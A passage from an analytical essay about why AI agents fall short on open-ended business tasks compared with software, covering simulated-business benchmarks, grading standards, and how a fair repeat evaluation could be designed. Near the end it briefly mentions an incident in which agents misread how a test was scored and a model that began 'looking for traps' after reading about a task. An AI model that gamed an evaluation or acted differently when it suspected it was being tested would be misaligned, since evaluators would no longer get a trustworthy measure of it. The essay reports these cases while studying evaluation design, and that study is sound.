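80,000 Hours attributes the gap mainly to training, which fits the argument about scarce feedback. But feedback can be missing during training, during the task, or both. In AutoVend, agents received sales figures every day and most still did worse than a simple rule, so feedback during a task isn't enough if an agent hasn't learned how to use it.

If training is the main cause, developers could raise scores on simulated businesses by training models on similar simulations. Higher profits would then be weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar decision.

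The length of the tasks is a weaker explanation. Agents can recreate programs that would take people weeks to write, so they can work towards a goal for a long time. When Chen and colleagues shortened CEO-Bench to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money, though a shorter run also leaves less time for spending to pay off. Length probably matters most when feedback is missing. A programmer can discover a mistake from the first day when a test fails, but a wrong assumption about a competitor can go unnoticed for months.

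Graders' standards could make the gap look larger than it is. A program can pass a test suite by producing the right output, however badly an agent wrote it, while a person who reads a business plan may object to every weak argument. Having people review the software as critically as they review the plans would show how much of the gap this difference explains. Grading standards can't explain the losses in Chen and colleagues' simulation, which had no grader. The $0 result doesn't depend on a grader either, but it is hard to interpret without a human comparison, since many people would also fail to make a profit in four days.

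Training therefore fits the evidence best, but none of these studies varied a model's training while keeping the task the same.

### What a repeat would have to show

METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. METR's *Featured Research* lists one later investigation, the August account of the Hugging Face attack. The agents in that incident were technically very skilled but wrong about how their test was scored, a contrast similar to the earlier one. But an incident has no human comparison and no fixed set of tasks, so it can't show whether judgement has improved.

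A repeat would have to give the older and newer models the same tasks, tools and time, and have the same graders assess both without knowing which model produced which work. If the true success rate rose from 20% with the older model to 40% with the newer one, each model would need about 80 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is ten attempts at each of eight tasks, but more tasks would be better, because repeated attempts at one task tend to fail for the same reason.

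The results on verifiable work would matter as well. Suppose the older model completes 80% of software projects and 20% of open-ended tasks, and the newer one completes 95% and 25%. The newer model's judgement may be a little better, but the gap between its two scores is 70 percentage points, up from 60 for the older model. If the open-ended score rose while the software score stayed the same, that would be evidence that judgement can improve separately from software skill.

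METR would also have to keep the tasks secret or write new ones of equal difficulty. A model that has read about a task may do better because it remembers a solution, or it may start looking for traps, as Fable 5.2 did.
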